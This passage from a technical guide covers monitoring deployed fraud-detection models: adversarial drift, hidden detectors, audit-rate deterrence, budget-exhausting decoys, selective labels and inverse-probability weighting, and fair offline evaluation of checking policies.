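| Gradual, with no reliable sign in the inputs | Periodic random sampling | Each halving of the tolerance costs about eight times as many labels |
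| Gradual, and the inputs have been a good guide to accuracy | MLDemon | No better than periodic sampling if the inputs stop being a guide |
| Sudden and harmful, with a clear change in the inputs | Input-triggered labelling | Buys nearly every label after a harmless change unless the firm sets a limit |
| A new relation between inputs and labels, with unchanged inputs | Label-history rule | Has to wait for its next label, and can take many times the theoretical minimum |
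| Sudden, of unknown kind | Hybrid rule with a spending limit | Slower than a label-history rule when only the labels change |
| Frequent but harmless changes in the inputs, such as seasons | Periodic random sampling, with predictions to stretch the labels | Slow after a long good record if the firm monitors the running average |
| Changed class proportions | Test on predicted labels, followed by a random audit | The test alone can't show harm |
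| Changed inputs, with no labels available | D3M | Misses changes that leave the inputs alone |
| Any drift, where the firm must show that the model is safe to use | Drift2Act's upper bound on error | Needs many labels and a fallback, even when the model is sound |
| Drift for which the firm already has a possible remedy | PORTAL's comparison of candidates | Gives up some of the benefit if the remedy nearly always helps |

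## When people adapt to the checks

In the payments example, fraudsters switched to their victims' own devices because the device lookup was catching them, and this made the lookup less useful. *Adversarial drift* is drift that people cause by changing their behaviour in response to the deployed model or its checks. December's foreign purchases, by contrast, would have happened whatever model the firm used.

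*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) describes how drift caused by attackers differs from other drift. Only the malicious cases change. Attackers study the deployed model's outputs before they act, so a firm with a different model would see different drift. They also try to make the model err, so any change that succeeds does harm.

According to *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection, malware authors often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools and revise them in response to the results. Payment fraudsters usually have no public copy of a bank's model to practise on, so they may learn more slowly, but they still learn from every accepted or refused payment. Attackers also choose when to change. A defence that responds only after measuring the drift is therefore always late, as *Concept drift mitigation through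 community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) points out.

### What a model gives away

Sethi and Kantardzic use an example with two yes-or-no features. In payment terms, suppose every honest payment comes from a familiar device and goes to a known payee, and every past fraud came from an unfamiliar device and went to an unknown payee.

If a model approves a payment only when two features both match those of honest payments, any fraud that gets through must match on both. Retraining on these two features can't separate that fraud from honest payments, and monitoring the inputs won't reveal it. A model that accepts a match on either feature is easier to get past, but a persistent attacker can still learn from its decisions that both features matter, and then match both.

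Now suppose the model uses only the device. An attacker can learn to use a familiar one, but the model's answers never depend on the payee, so they don't show that the payee matters. Many of the new frauds will go to unknown payees. The firm can notice the combination of a familiar device with an unknown payee, which it has never seen before, and retrain the model to use the payee.

Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, extend the example to any number of features and an attacker who tries combinations at random. With ten features, their formulas give:

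| Features that must match an honest case | Chance that an attempt gets through | Chance that a successful attempt looks exactly honest |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 1 in 1,024 | Certain |
| Five, chosen at random each time | 1 in 32 | 1 in 32 |
| One particular feature | 1 in 2 | 1 in 512 |
| Any one of the ten | 1,023 in 1,024 | 1 in 1,023 |

The strictest rule blocks the most attacks but leaves the firm least able to recover from a successful one. Few firms would accept a rule that lets half of all attempts through, and real attackers don't guess at random. The example is a better argument for holding some information back than for deploying a weak model.

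### Why margin density misses these attacks

In 2017, Sethi and Kantardzic proposed MD3, a detector that monitors margin density (the share of inputs near the decision boundary) without labels. If a model has no natural measure of closeness to the boundary, MD3 trains many small models on random subsets of the features and counts the inputs on which they disagree.

MD3 works when drift changes only a few of the informative features. Models that rely on those features then disagree with the other models, and the share of uncertain inputs rises. On ordinary drift, MD3 performed about as well as a method that used every label.

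An attacker who has studied the model and imitates several features at once doesn't cause this disagreement. The small models all classify the attack as an honest case, so it falls well away from the boundary, and margin density, the measure of uncertainty that MD3 tracks, hardly changes.

### A detector that attackers can't probe

Sethi and Kantardzic's remedy, *Predict-Detect*, keeps half of the features out of the model that attackers can study:

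1. Rank the features by how well each separates the classes in past data.
2. Deal them out in turn to two sets, so that each set gets some of the best features.
3. Train a prediction model on one set and a hidden detector on the other. Both learn to predict the label.
4. Use past data to find how often the two normally disagree and how much that rate varies.
5. For each new input, run both models but release only the prediction model's answer. Update a running average of the disagreement rate.
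6. If the average moves more than three standard deviations from normal, buy labels for the next batch of inputs.
7. If the labels show that accuracy has fallen sharply, retrain both models. Otherwise, carry on.

An attacker who has learned to get past the prediction model doesn't know what would get past the detector, so the two disagree on many attacks. The firm can use this disagreement to decide when to buy labels, then use the labels to check whether anything is wrong.

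Sethi and Kantardzic tested this on artificial data, mouse movements of people and bots, phishing websites, and handwritten zeros and eights. They simulated the attacks because a fixed data set can't contain attacks that respond to the deployed model. Each stream had 20,000 inputs, half of them malicious, and the main attack began halfway through. The table gives percentage accuracy over the whole stream.

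| Method | Artificial | Mouse movements | Phishing | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update the model | 74.2 | 74.3 | 68.9 | 71.9 |
| Margin density | 74.2 | 73.9 | 68.5 | 71.7 |
| Hidden detector, same split after retraining | 85.4 | 97.4 | 90.1 | 91.8 |
| Hidden detector, new split after retraining | 93.7 | 96.5 | 91.3 | 92.9 |
| Track accuracy with every label | 95.7 | 97.7 | 93.8 | 95.6 |

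Margin density detected none of these attacks. The hidden detector found all of them and used labels for 2.5% to 5% of inputs. In longer streams with five attacks each, it needed labels for 5% to 7% of inputs, averaging under 6%. Its accuracy was 1.9 points below that of the fully labelled method when the split changed after each attack, and 3.6 points below when the split stayed the same throughout.

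The labelling figure depends heavily on how often the attacks come. In the longer streams, each alarm led to labelling 1,000 of the 100,000 inputs, so five alarms required labels for 5% of the inputs and each false alarm added 1%. The comparison also lacks a rule that continuously labels a small random sample. After an attack, the unchanged model was wrong on roughly half of all inputs, and about 20 random labels would have been enough to show that.

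### When attacks are rare

Attacks are harder for the detector to catch at a payment firm, where only 1% of payments are fraudulent. Suppose the two models normally disagree on 5% of payments, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and the alarm sounds three standard deviations above that, at 8%. If half of all inputs were attacks and every attack started making the models disagree, a running average over about 500 inputs would pass 8% after about 33 inputs. With 1% fraud, the average would level off just below 6%, and the alarm would probably never sound.

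Sethi and Kantardzic lowered the alarm threshold to 1.5 standard deviations for streams with few attacks, but did not test streams with less than 5% attacks. They also changed which inputs to label after an alarm, taking up to half from the cases where the models disagree and the rest from the other cases. On artificial data with 5% attacks and a limit of 25 labels, this raised the malicious share of the labelled cases from 4% to 48%, and the F1 score rose from 0.66 to 0.84. These labels are good for retraining but can't also serve as an audit.

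### What the hidden detector costs

Holding features back makes the prediction model less accurate in ordinary times. Sethi and Kantardzic split the features of five security data sets in two and compared a model that used the weaker half with one that used every feature. Accuracy fell by a percentage point or less on four of the data sets, and from 96.3% to 92.1% on the phishing data. The firm can hide fewer features, but with only 10% hidden, false alarms appeared on two of the four simulated streams. Sethi and Kantardzic suggest hiding 25% to 50%.

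Those data sets have between 26 and 499 features, whereas the payment firm has only three checks. The firm could use the second model to choose which payments to review, and run the lookup as a hidden check on a random 10% of payments. The hidden check would cost 50 a day, the price of ten reviews. The firm would learn slowly from it, because the sample would contain only about ten frauds a day.

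The split also fails if changing one feature changes another. Suppose the prediction model uses a device's age and the detector uses its software version. A fraudster who switches to the victim's phone changes both, even though he could learn nothing about the software version from the model's answers. Features that change together therefore belong in the same set. Sethi and Kantardzic mentioned more careful ways of splitting correlated features but did not test them.

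An attacker may also know what honest cases look like without having to probe the model. *Learn to Adapt* (Kuppa and Le-Khac, 2022) assumes that attackers have access to data like the defender's and know which features the defender uses. Such an attacker could imitate the hidden features too.

### What leaks when the firm uses the detector

The detector stays hidden only while its output has no visible effect. If the firm refuses payments that the detector flags, attackers can learn about the hidden features from the refusals, just as they learned about the other features from the prediction model.

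Human review causes a milder form of the same problem, because an analyst who labels a suspicious payment usually also stops it. The firm could let payments through and review them afterwards, but it would then lose the money on any that were fraudulent. If 12 of 25 reviewed payments were frauds, it would lose 2,400.

Retraining can also leak information, because a new split moves some hidden features into the prediction model, where attackers can study them. Keeping the old split avoids this, but in the tests it lowered accuracy by about two points on average. Sethi and Kantardzic advise keeping the old split as long as it still gives good predictions. They knew of no documented attack that combined information from several rounds of retraining, but considered one possible.

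Attackers may also target the retraining. Kuppa and Le-Khac describe how attackers can gradually introduce manipulated cases until a drift detector treats malicious behaviour as normal. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) found that attacks designed for malware classifiers work differently against drift detectors, so a firm can't assume that tests of its classifier cover this risk.

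### Should security depend on a secret?

Security engineers have long objected to designs like this, on the principle that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. This is Kerckhoffs's principle, from an 1883 work on military cryptography. Sethi and Kantardzic reply that they hide only the importance of each feature, so attackers may know that the firm records both the device and the payee.

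This answers only part of the objection. An attacker who knows the design can assume that every recorded feature matters and try to imitate them all. The secret is also hard to replace, because a firm can't find new features that predict fraud as quickly as it can change a leaked password. A hidden detector is therefore useful for noticing attacks sooner, but the firm should have other protection for when the secret gets out.

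Random checks offer such protection. The firm can publish the chance of a check and keep secret only which cases it will pick, making a new random draw each time. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) argues that concealing a given audit rate deters people no better than announcing it in a single encounter. People respond to the rate they expect, and the argument assumes this is no higher than the actual rate. Secrecy could help if they overestimated the rate or disliked uncertainty.

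### How much random checking deters fraud

Inspection games are mathematical models of an inspector who can't check everyone and people who decide whether to break a rule. In *Audit Games* (2013), a defender can inspect one of many targets. The defender chooses and announces the probability of inspecting each target, expecting the attacker to then pick the most attractive one. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several inspectors.

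Suppose a fraud gains $G$ if it succeeds, a fraudster loses $L$ if the firm catches it, and a check catches a fraud with probability $d$. If the firm checks a share $p$ of cases, fraud doesn't pay when

$$p > \frac{G}{d\,(G+L)}.$$

If a fraudster gains 100 when not caught and loses 900 when caught, a perfect check deters fraud if the firm checks more than 10% of cases. If the check catches only 80% of the frauds it is applied to, the firm must check more than 12.5%.

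People can adapt to a fixed rule for choosing what to check. If a firm reviews every payment above 500 and none below, fraudsters will send payments of 499. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) shows the general pattern in a model of false claims for benefits or credit. In the model, anyone who lies makes the claim with the highest payment minus the expected penalty, so false claims concentrate where auditing is weakest relative to the payment.

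The firm can avoid creating a safe amount by raising the chance of a check smoothly with payment size. With a loss of 900 and perfect checks, it needs to check 10% of payments of 100, 36% of payments of 499 and 53% of payments of 1,000.

If the firm's budget doesn't cover those rates, the firm can still reduce the most a fraudster can expect to earn from one fraud. Suppose 9,000 payments a day offer a fraudster 100 each and 1,000 offer 400 each. Deterring all fraud would take about 1,210 perfect checks a day, but the budget covers only 500. If the firm checks 5% of both kinds, a large fraud still earns 335 on average. If it checks 2.8% of the small payments and 25.2% of the large ones, a fraud of either size earns about 72 on average. Das and colleagues similarly use audit rates that equalise the value of different lies.

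### Where deterrence breaks down

The required rate depends on how much fraudsters lose when caught, which the firm often can't control. If the payment firm spent its whole budget on 500 random reviews, it would catch 4.5% of frauds. That would deter a fraud worth 200 only if the fraudster lost more than about 4,200 when caught, and a fraudster whose payment is only refused loses almost nothing.

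Das and colleagues give two real examples of penalty rules. In Virginia, drivers caught evading a toll owe the toll plus a fee of up to $100. At the full fee, checking just under 5% of drivers is enough to make evading a $5 toll unprofitable. China's export-control authority fines unlicensed exporters between five and ten times their illicit turnover. By the same reasoning, the required checking rate is 20% at the lower fine and 10% at the higher one, whatever the size of the sale.

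A penalty can fail to deter people who have many accounts. Suppose a fraudster gains 100 from each undetected fraud and, when caught, loses only an account that costs 10 to replace. If the check catches 80% of frauds, each attempt still earns 12 on average, even when the firm checks every payment. The firm would do better to make accounts harder to open or to link those that belong to the same person.

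The firm also rarely knows how much a fraudster stands to gain. A checking rate set to deter frauds worth 100 won't stop one worth 300, which takes a rate of about 31% at the same penalty and catch rate. The firm can try different rates, but a deterred fraudster leaves no record of how large a gain would have tempted them. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that, when people differ in how much they lose if caught, the best single rate often deters only those with the most to lose, so some remaining fraud doesn't prove that the rate is wrong.

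Once the checking rate is high enough to deter fraud, further checks only add costs and wrongful refusals. If the payment firm raised its rate from 12.5% to 20%, it would order another 750 reviews a day. At the 3% error rate assumed in *PixSim*, analysts would wrongly refuse about 22 more genuine payments a day.

A firm can save on checks by making penalties harsher, since checking at a 1% rate with a loss of 9,900 for those caught deters the same fraud as checking at a 10% rate with a loss of 900. But anyone the firm wrongly accuses then suffers the harsher penalty. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a firm that doesn't bear this harm will choose severe penalties and few checks, while a planner who takes it into account will choose milder penalties and more checks.

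### Features that people can fake

*Strategic classification* is the study of how to choose a model when people change their features in response to it. Some changes are real improvements and others are fakes. When the model is the only tool, the usual advice is to drop easily faked features or give them less weight, but honest applicants then lose the benefit of useful evidence. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti add audits, so a lender can keep these features and check some of the applicants' claims.

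In one lending example, an applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6, fake a higher income for 0.3 or fake assets for 0.2. Acceptance is worth 1. An applicant caught faking loses that and pays a penalty of 1, for a total loss of 2. If the lender checks 5% of claims, the expected loss from being caught is only 0.1, so the applicant fakes assets, at a total cost of 0.3. If the lender checks 40%, the expected loss is 0.8. Faking assets then costs 1.0 and faking income 1.1, so the applicant earns the credential for 0.6 instead.

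The lender can deter faking by auditing often enough that the expected loss from an audit is at least as large as the saving from faking. Here that takes a rate of 20% for assets and 15% for income, so the lender doesn't need to go as high as 40%. But it has to check both, because an applicant who faces checks only on assets will fake income instead.

Audits are hard to plan when people can fake many features. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that finding the best audit rates under a hard cap on inspections is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every large case. Replacing the cap with a price per inspection makes the problem tractable if the aim is to deter fakes. A firm with only a few features to audit can solve either version exactly.

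The decision rule also affects how hard it is to design audits. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020) found that the best audit policy is simple when everyone above a fixed score receives a benefit, but that a good policy is much harder to find when only the top few do.

### Attacks on the budget

People can also weaken checks by wasting the few reviews a team has time to do. In web security, Kuppa and Le-Khac estimate that analysts take eight hours to label 0.01% of a day's data from a stream of more than a million samples.

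Suppose a gang sends the payment firm 400 decoys, harmless payments that look as suspicious as the 400 it normally reviews each day. With a fixed threshold, the firm orders 800 reviews and spends another 2,000 a day. A percentile filter or an adjustable price keeps spending near the budget, but half of the reviews then go to decoys. The firm catches 27 frauds instead of 54 and loses another 5,400 a day. If the gang gains what the firm loses, it profits as long as each decoy costs less than 13.50.

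The firm can respond by making decoys harder to send, for example by asking customers to confirm suspicious payments before an analyst sees them. It can also limit the number of reviews for each group of linked accounts, and hold any further suspicious payments from that group until someone can review them.

Random reviews are much harder to fill with decoys. Decoys make up less than 4% of all payments, so only one or two of 40 randomly chosen reviews would go to them.

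Drift alarms need similar protection. If each alarm from a hidden detector triggers 500 reviews, one false alarm uses up the firm's budget for a day. A daily limit on these reviews prevents overspending, but attackers could exhaust it with false alarms before a real attack. The firm should therefore set aside money for random reviews and not spend it on reviews triggered by alarms.

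## Measuring whether the selection policy works

A selection policy determines which cases a firm learns about. The payment firm soon learns the true label of a payment that an analyst has reviewed. For other payments, it has to wait for a customer to complain, and some customers never do. Labels are *selective* when an earlier decision determines which ones anyone sees.

*The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, illustrates this with bail. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge released that defendant, so the records can't show whether an algorithm would have been right to release someone the judge jailed. Medicine has long had the same problem, called verification bias. Estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong if only selected patients get the definitive test, as *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains.

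Suppose the payment firm reviews the 300 payments with the highest scores and finds 48 frauds. Its hit rate is 16%, and would be the same whether ten other frauds went through that day or a thousand. The firm could raise the hit rate by reviewing fewer payments, because fraud is most concentrated at the top of the ranking. The firm needs to know its *recall*, the share of all frauds that it finds.

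### Weighting each case by its chance of a check

The firm therefore draws another 100 payments at random from the remaining 9,700 and reviews them too. The analysts, who we assume for now make no mistakes, find one fraud. Each of the 9,700 payments had a 1 in 97 chance of being drawn, so that one fraud represents an estimated 97 frauds among them.

This correction is *inverse-probability weighting*. It counts each checked case as one over its chance of being checked:

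$$\hat{F} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{checked}} \frac{y_i}{p_i},$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if case $i$ is a fraud and 0 if not, and $p_i$ is its chance of being checked. The 48 frauds chosen by score were certain to get a review, so each counts once. The estimate is 48 + 97 = 145 frauds, and the recall of the scores is 48/145, or 33%.

The estimate is right on average, because a payment with a 1 in 97 chance of being sampled appears in an average of one sample out of 97 and then counts 97 times. It can be far off on a single day. With one fraud in 100 reviews, the 95% interval for the number of missed frauds runs from about 2 to 530, so recall could be from 8% to 95%. In the original example, the firm has 100 frauds a day, so the actual number missed by the scores would have been 52. If the sample had contained no fraud, the estimate would have been zero, but the interval would still have reached about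 350.

If analysts recognise only 90% of frauds, the firm should divide both counts by 0.9. That gives about 161 frauds, of which the score-based reviews caught 48, or 30%.

The firm has to record each payment's chance of being reviewed when it chooses which payments to review, because it may not be able to work out that chance later. The chance must also be above zero for every payment. If the firm never reviews payments below 10, no weighting of the reviewed payments can show how many payments below 10 are fraudulent.

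### What more random reviews buy

The lookup's top 400 payments each day contain 60 frauds, with 48 in the first 300 and 12 in the next 100. Reviewing 100 random payments instead of that last 100 finds about one fraud, so each day of random sampling misses about 11 more frauds, worth 2,200. The table shows what the firm gets in return if it keeps finding 48 frauds a day by score and one per 100 random reviews.

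| Days | Random reviews | 95% interval for missed frauds per day | Interval for recall | Frauds given up in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 to 530 | 8% to 95% | 11 |
| 4 | 400 | 26 to 250 | 16% to 64% | 44 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 47 to 180 | 21% to 51% | 110 |
| 30 | 3,000 | 66 to 140 | 26% to 42% | 330 |

A month of sampling costs 66,000 in fraud losses, so the firm should sample for that long only if the more precise result could change what it does. If fraud changes during the month, the result will be an average of old and new conditions.

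The firm can get more from the same 100 reviews by sampling riskier payments at a higher rate. Suppose that, of the 52 missed frauds, 35 are among the 700 payments just below the cut-off and 17 are among the other 9,000. The firm draws 50 payments from each group, so each fraud it finds counts as 14 frauds in the first group and 180 in the second. The standard deviation of the estimate falls from 71 frauds to 59, and the firm finds an average of 2.6 frauds a day instead of 0.5.

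Henderson, Chugg and colleagues studied a larger version of this problem with the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022). The IRS audits about 15,000 randomly drawn tax returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, and separately audits suspicious returns to collect money. Henderson and colleagues tried to do both with one set of audits:

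1. Predict how much each return would yield, and audit a few of the highest outright.
2. Sort the returns into groups with similar predictions.
3. Pick a group at random, with higher chances for groups with higher predictions, and then pick a return within it at random.
4. Estimate the total with inverse-probability weights.

This method collected about as much money as the others, and its estimate of unpaid tax was right on average, though the estimate varied more. A greedy policy, which audited the returns with the highest predicted unpaid tax and used its model to estimate the rest, also collected well, but its estimate was badly biased. Even a small share of random audits greatly reduced that bias, but was not guaranteed to remove it. Henderson and colleagues could measure the bias because they treated nine years of random audits as the whole population, so they knew the result for every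 return.

### A fair test before launch

A firm can try out a policy on past cases before it risks money on it. The test should imitate live use:

1. Run through the cases in the order in which they arrived, and release each label only on the date when the firm really received it.
2. Make the policy choose its checks and reach a decision on each case before it learns from that case.
3. Set thresholds and other options on an earlier period than the one that produces the final score.
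4. Charge the policy for everything it uses, including the cheap checks and computing that help it choose.

The results mean little without something to compare them with. In the payments example, with analysts who recognise 90% of frauds, the comparison looks like this:

| Policy | Cost per day | Frauds caught |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | 0 |
| Reviews of random payments | 2,500 | 4.5 |
| Second-model plan | 2,500 | 45 |
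| Lookup plan | 2,500 | 54 |
| Review of every payment | 50,000 | 90 |

Comparing the policy with random reviews at equal spending shows how much the selection contributes. Reviewing everything is unaffordable, but it sets the upper limit on what any policy could achieve, and the lookup plan reaches 60% of that limit at 5% of the cost. A firm should also compare the policy with the one it uses now and with a fixed set of checks applied to every case.

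Leaving out the selector's cost can reverse the ranking of plans. The second-model plan catches more than three times as many frauds per review as the lookup plan, but it catches fewer for the same money.

Bae measured this effect in *Sampling Luck Masquerades as Allocation Gain* (2026), using programs that plan delivery-style routes by generating many candidates and keeping the shortest. On a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar problems, giving some problems more attempts than others improved results by about 12% for two of the programs. That figure leaves out the attempts needed to decide which problems should get more. A simpler rule, whose 20 trial attempts per problem did count against the budget, improved results by only 3% to 5%. For one program on familiar problems alone, counting the trials made the results 3% worse than an equal split. The figures that count the trials are exploratory,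 and Bae has not recomputed them since correcting other parts of the paper.

The gain may also come from information that the firm won't have in live use. In *Give Up to Get More* (2026), Bae compared policies for dividing a budget of repeated language-model attempts among mathematics, programming and formal-proof problems. With records of a related model's past success on the same problems, one policy raised the share solved on the hardest set from 14% to 27%. Without such records, no policy beat giving each problem an attempt in turn. The best published rule that gives harder problems more attempts captured at least half of the possible gain on sets where the model solved most problems, but at most 13% on hard sets. A firm should therefore test a policy separately on its quiet weeks and its bad weeks.

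Past data may not contain the changes that the firm fears, but it can add them:

| Change | How to create it in past data | Result to look for |
|---|---|---|
| A phone update makes familiar devices look new | Mark a random share of familiar devices as new | Spending returns to the budget quickly |
| Fraud doubles | Insert each past fraud twice | The firm catches more fraud without overspending |
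| Fraudsters use victims' devices | Give frauds the lookup results of genuine payments | Money moves from the lookup to the second model |
| A telephone scam | Insert frauds that copy the details of genuine payments | Random reviews find some of them |
| December shopping | Repeat genuine foreign purchases | Few extra checks or audits |

Each change should happen overnight in one test and over several weeks in another, because a policy that works in one may fail in the other. Past data can't show how fraudsters would respond to the new policy.

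### Why past records can mislead

A replay also needs the results of checks the new policy would choose, but the firm has results only for the checks the old policy chose. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes the core difficulty, which is that the evaluation data come from the decision system the firm wants to improve.

Suppose the firm has run the second model only on the 400 payments a day that the lookup flagged, and now considers a policy that would also run it on some of the other 9,600. Three shortcuts are tempting, and von Kleist, Zamanian and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Time-varying Feature Settings*, found that all three give biased results:

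- The firm can block any purchase whose result is missing. The new policy then looks cheaper than it would be, and usually less accurate.
- It can fill in the average score. The second model then appears to reveal nothing about those payments.
- It can use only payments with every result on record. Those are the flagged ones, of which 15% are fraudulent instead of 1%.

Weighting works better if the old policy made some purchases at random. Suppose it had also run the second model on a random 2% of the unflagged payments, or 192 a day, at a cost of about 38. Each of those payments would get a weight of 50. They would include fewer than one fraud a day, so the firm would need about a month to collect 24 frauds.

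Which method is valid depends on whether two assumptions hold. The first is that a check doesn't change what it measures. A text message asking the customer to confirm a payment could violate this assumption by warning the fraudster. The second is that past choices of checks depended only on recorded data. An analyst who ordered a check because a caller sounded nervous would violate this assumption, unless the analyst wrote that down.

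| Assumptions that hold | Usable approach |
|---|---|
| Both | Simulate the new policy on past cases, block missing purchases, and reweight to correct for the blocking |
| Only that checks change nothing | Treat unbought results as missing data and correct for how they came to be missing |
| Only that choices used recorded data | Reweight whole sequences of past purchases that match the new policy's |
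| Neither | None; past data can't give the answer |

Von Kleist and colleagues developed the approach in the first row, which requires less of the records. In one of their tests on artificial data, every past case included a certain feature. Matching whole sequences failed for policies that sometimes skip that feature, because no past sequence had skipped it. Their simulation could still evaluate those policies because it can hide a recorded value, though it can't supply one that was never collected. In another test, only 0.007% of cases had every feature, and all the weighting methods failed for a policy that always collects every feature. A companion paper, *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Static Feature Settings* (2023), adapts the approach to features that don't change while the policy is choosing, such as a device's age at the time of a payment.

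Later work has not removed this limit. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Temporal Observation Protocols* (2026) notes that reweighting can't establish the value of measurements that the old rules never took, so any estimate of that value has to rest on assumptions about how those measurements relate to the recorded ones. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives single estimates when selection depended only on recorded data and every kind of case had some chance of selection. If the person choosing saw more than the records show, it can give only a range, and only for certain measures of loss. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) warned in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections often fail even when the records are complete, because experienced staff tend to treat similar cases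 alike, which leaves some kinds of case with almost no chance of a different decision.

A deployed policy can also change the cases it is applied to. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) models a lender who sees outcomes only for applicants above a score threshold. The lender's published model also affects who applies and what features they have. Data from accepted applicants then reflect both the old threshold and people's reactions to the old model.

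If a firm can't tell from its records whether the new policy is better, it can run a small live trial that randomly assigns payments to the old or new policy. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a policy that catches 54% of frauds and one that catches 45%, the trial needs about 480 frauds under each. This takes about ten days if half of the payments go to each policy, plus the wait for customers to report the frauds that the policies missed. If only 5% of payments go to the new policy, the trial needs about 50 days.

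### Luck that looks like a better policy

Suppose a firm tries 20 versions of a policy for one day each, and every version catches 54 frauds a day on average. Daily catches vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about seven. The best of the 20 will probably catch about 67 on its day, and the firm will think that version catches nearly a quarter more fraud, though it will still average 54 a day if the firm keeps using it.

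The same thing happens when a firm uses the same data to choose how to divide its budget and to measure the gain. Bae's paper on route planning was meant to expose this error but contains a different one. The table shows, for three programs, the gain on familiar problems from using the best division of attempts instead of an equal one.

| Program | Same data used to choose and to test | Half used to choose, half to test | Exact gain |
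|---|---|---|---|
| POMO | 2.23% | 0.49% | 1.57% |
| AM | 2.57% | 0.17% | 1.12% |
| SymNCO | 2.21% | 0.22% | 1.19% |

The first column is too high because the procedure fitted noise in its own estimates. The first version of the paper therefore relied on the second column and reported no detectable gain. In November 2026, Bae published a correction that used exact calculations over all orderings of the stored attempts and found a real gain of 1.1% to 1.6%. Splitting the data had understated the gain because estimates from half of the attempts don't reflect the results with all of them. The larger gain on mixed problems remained after the correction, at 13.9% for AM and 12.0% for SymNCO with split data.

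A payment firm can avoid both errors by choosing its policy on one set of complete weeks and measuring it on later complete weeks, with the same daily volume and budget. If it adjusts the policy after seeing the result, it needs new weeks to measure the revised policy.

### Signs of failure after launch

Once the policy is live, the same symptom can have several causes that need different fixes. The firm can tell most of these causes apart with data it already has or with a few random checks.

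| Sign | Likely causes | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Spending above plan | More payments; more checks per payment after a shift in scores; higher prices; costs counted late | Split spending into payments × checks per payment × price per check, counted when ordered, and see which has risen |
| Fewer frauds found per check | Less fraud; a worse selector; tired or hurried analysts; decoys | Compare the fraud rate in random reviews, have a second analyst repeat some cleared cases, and look for linked accounts among the false alarms |
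| Selected and random samples disagree after weighting | A new fraud with low scores; chance; wrongly recorded selection chances; analysts who judge random cases less carefully | Compute the interval, inspect the frauds found at random, recount the selection chances, and mix both kinds of case in one unmarked queue |
| A check always chosen | It is worth its price everywhere; a wrong price or a default setting | Withhold it from a small random share of cases and compare the losses |
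| A check never chosen | It is useless; its estimated value is out of date; its data feed is broken | Buy it for a random sample, confirm that its results vary, and estimate its value again |
| Growing queues | More alerts; longer cases; fewer analysts | Compare alerts per day, minutes per case and staffed hours with their planned values |

For example, suppose the 300 reviews chosen by score suddenly find 24 frauds a day instead of 48. The random reviews should also find half as many if fraud has halved, but as many as before or slightly more if the selector has got worse. At 100 random reviews a day, that is a difference between about 15 frauds a month and about 30. This is just enough to tell the two explanations apart, but it takes a month to collect, so the firm should check the data feeds for faults first.

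Review backlogs can also distort the other measurements. The lookup plan's 400 reviews take all 48 of the analysts' hours, so an extra 20 alerts a day would create a backlog that never clears. If the analysts then drop the randomly sampled cases first and complete only 60 of the 100, each fraud found among them should count for about 162 instead of 97. A firm that keeps using 97 will underestimate how much fraud it is missing.

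Published studies suggest that many teams don't measure their monitoring this closely. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries, and 77% said they monitor their deployed systems. When asked how, 47% reported automated monitoring, 19% manual monitoring and 9% reliance on user feedback. Those who described difficulties mentioned false alarms that wear people out, the cost of labels, and the work of choosing metrics and alert thresholds. The sample came from social media and a paid survey panel, and two thirds of respondents worked in teams of ten or fewer, so large banks may do better.

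There is little evidence that monitoring tools work. In their 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues found that 45 of the 78 sources presenting an approach or tool offered no formal evaluation, and another 24 tested it only offline or under controlled conditions. They also found that software does most of the observing and alerting, while people still do much of the configuration, investigation and repair.

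About 40% of the survey's respondents needed at least three days, and sometimes more than a week, to find and fix a problem. The payment firm loses 4,500 a day if it stays on the lookup plan after fraudsters switch devices, so a week's delay costs it 31,500.
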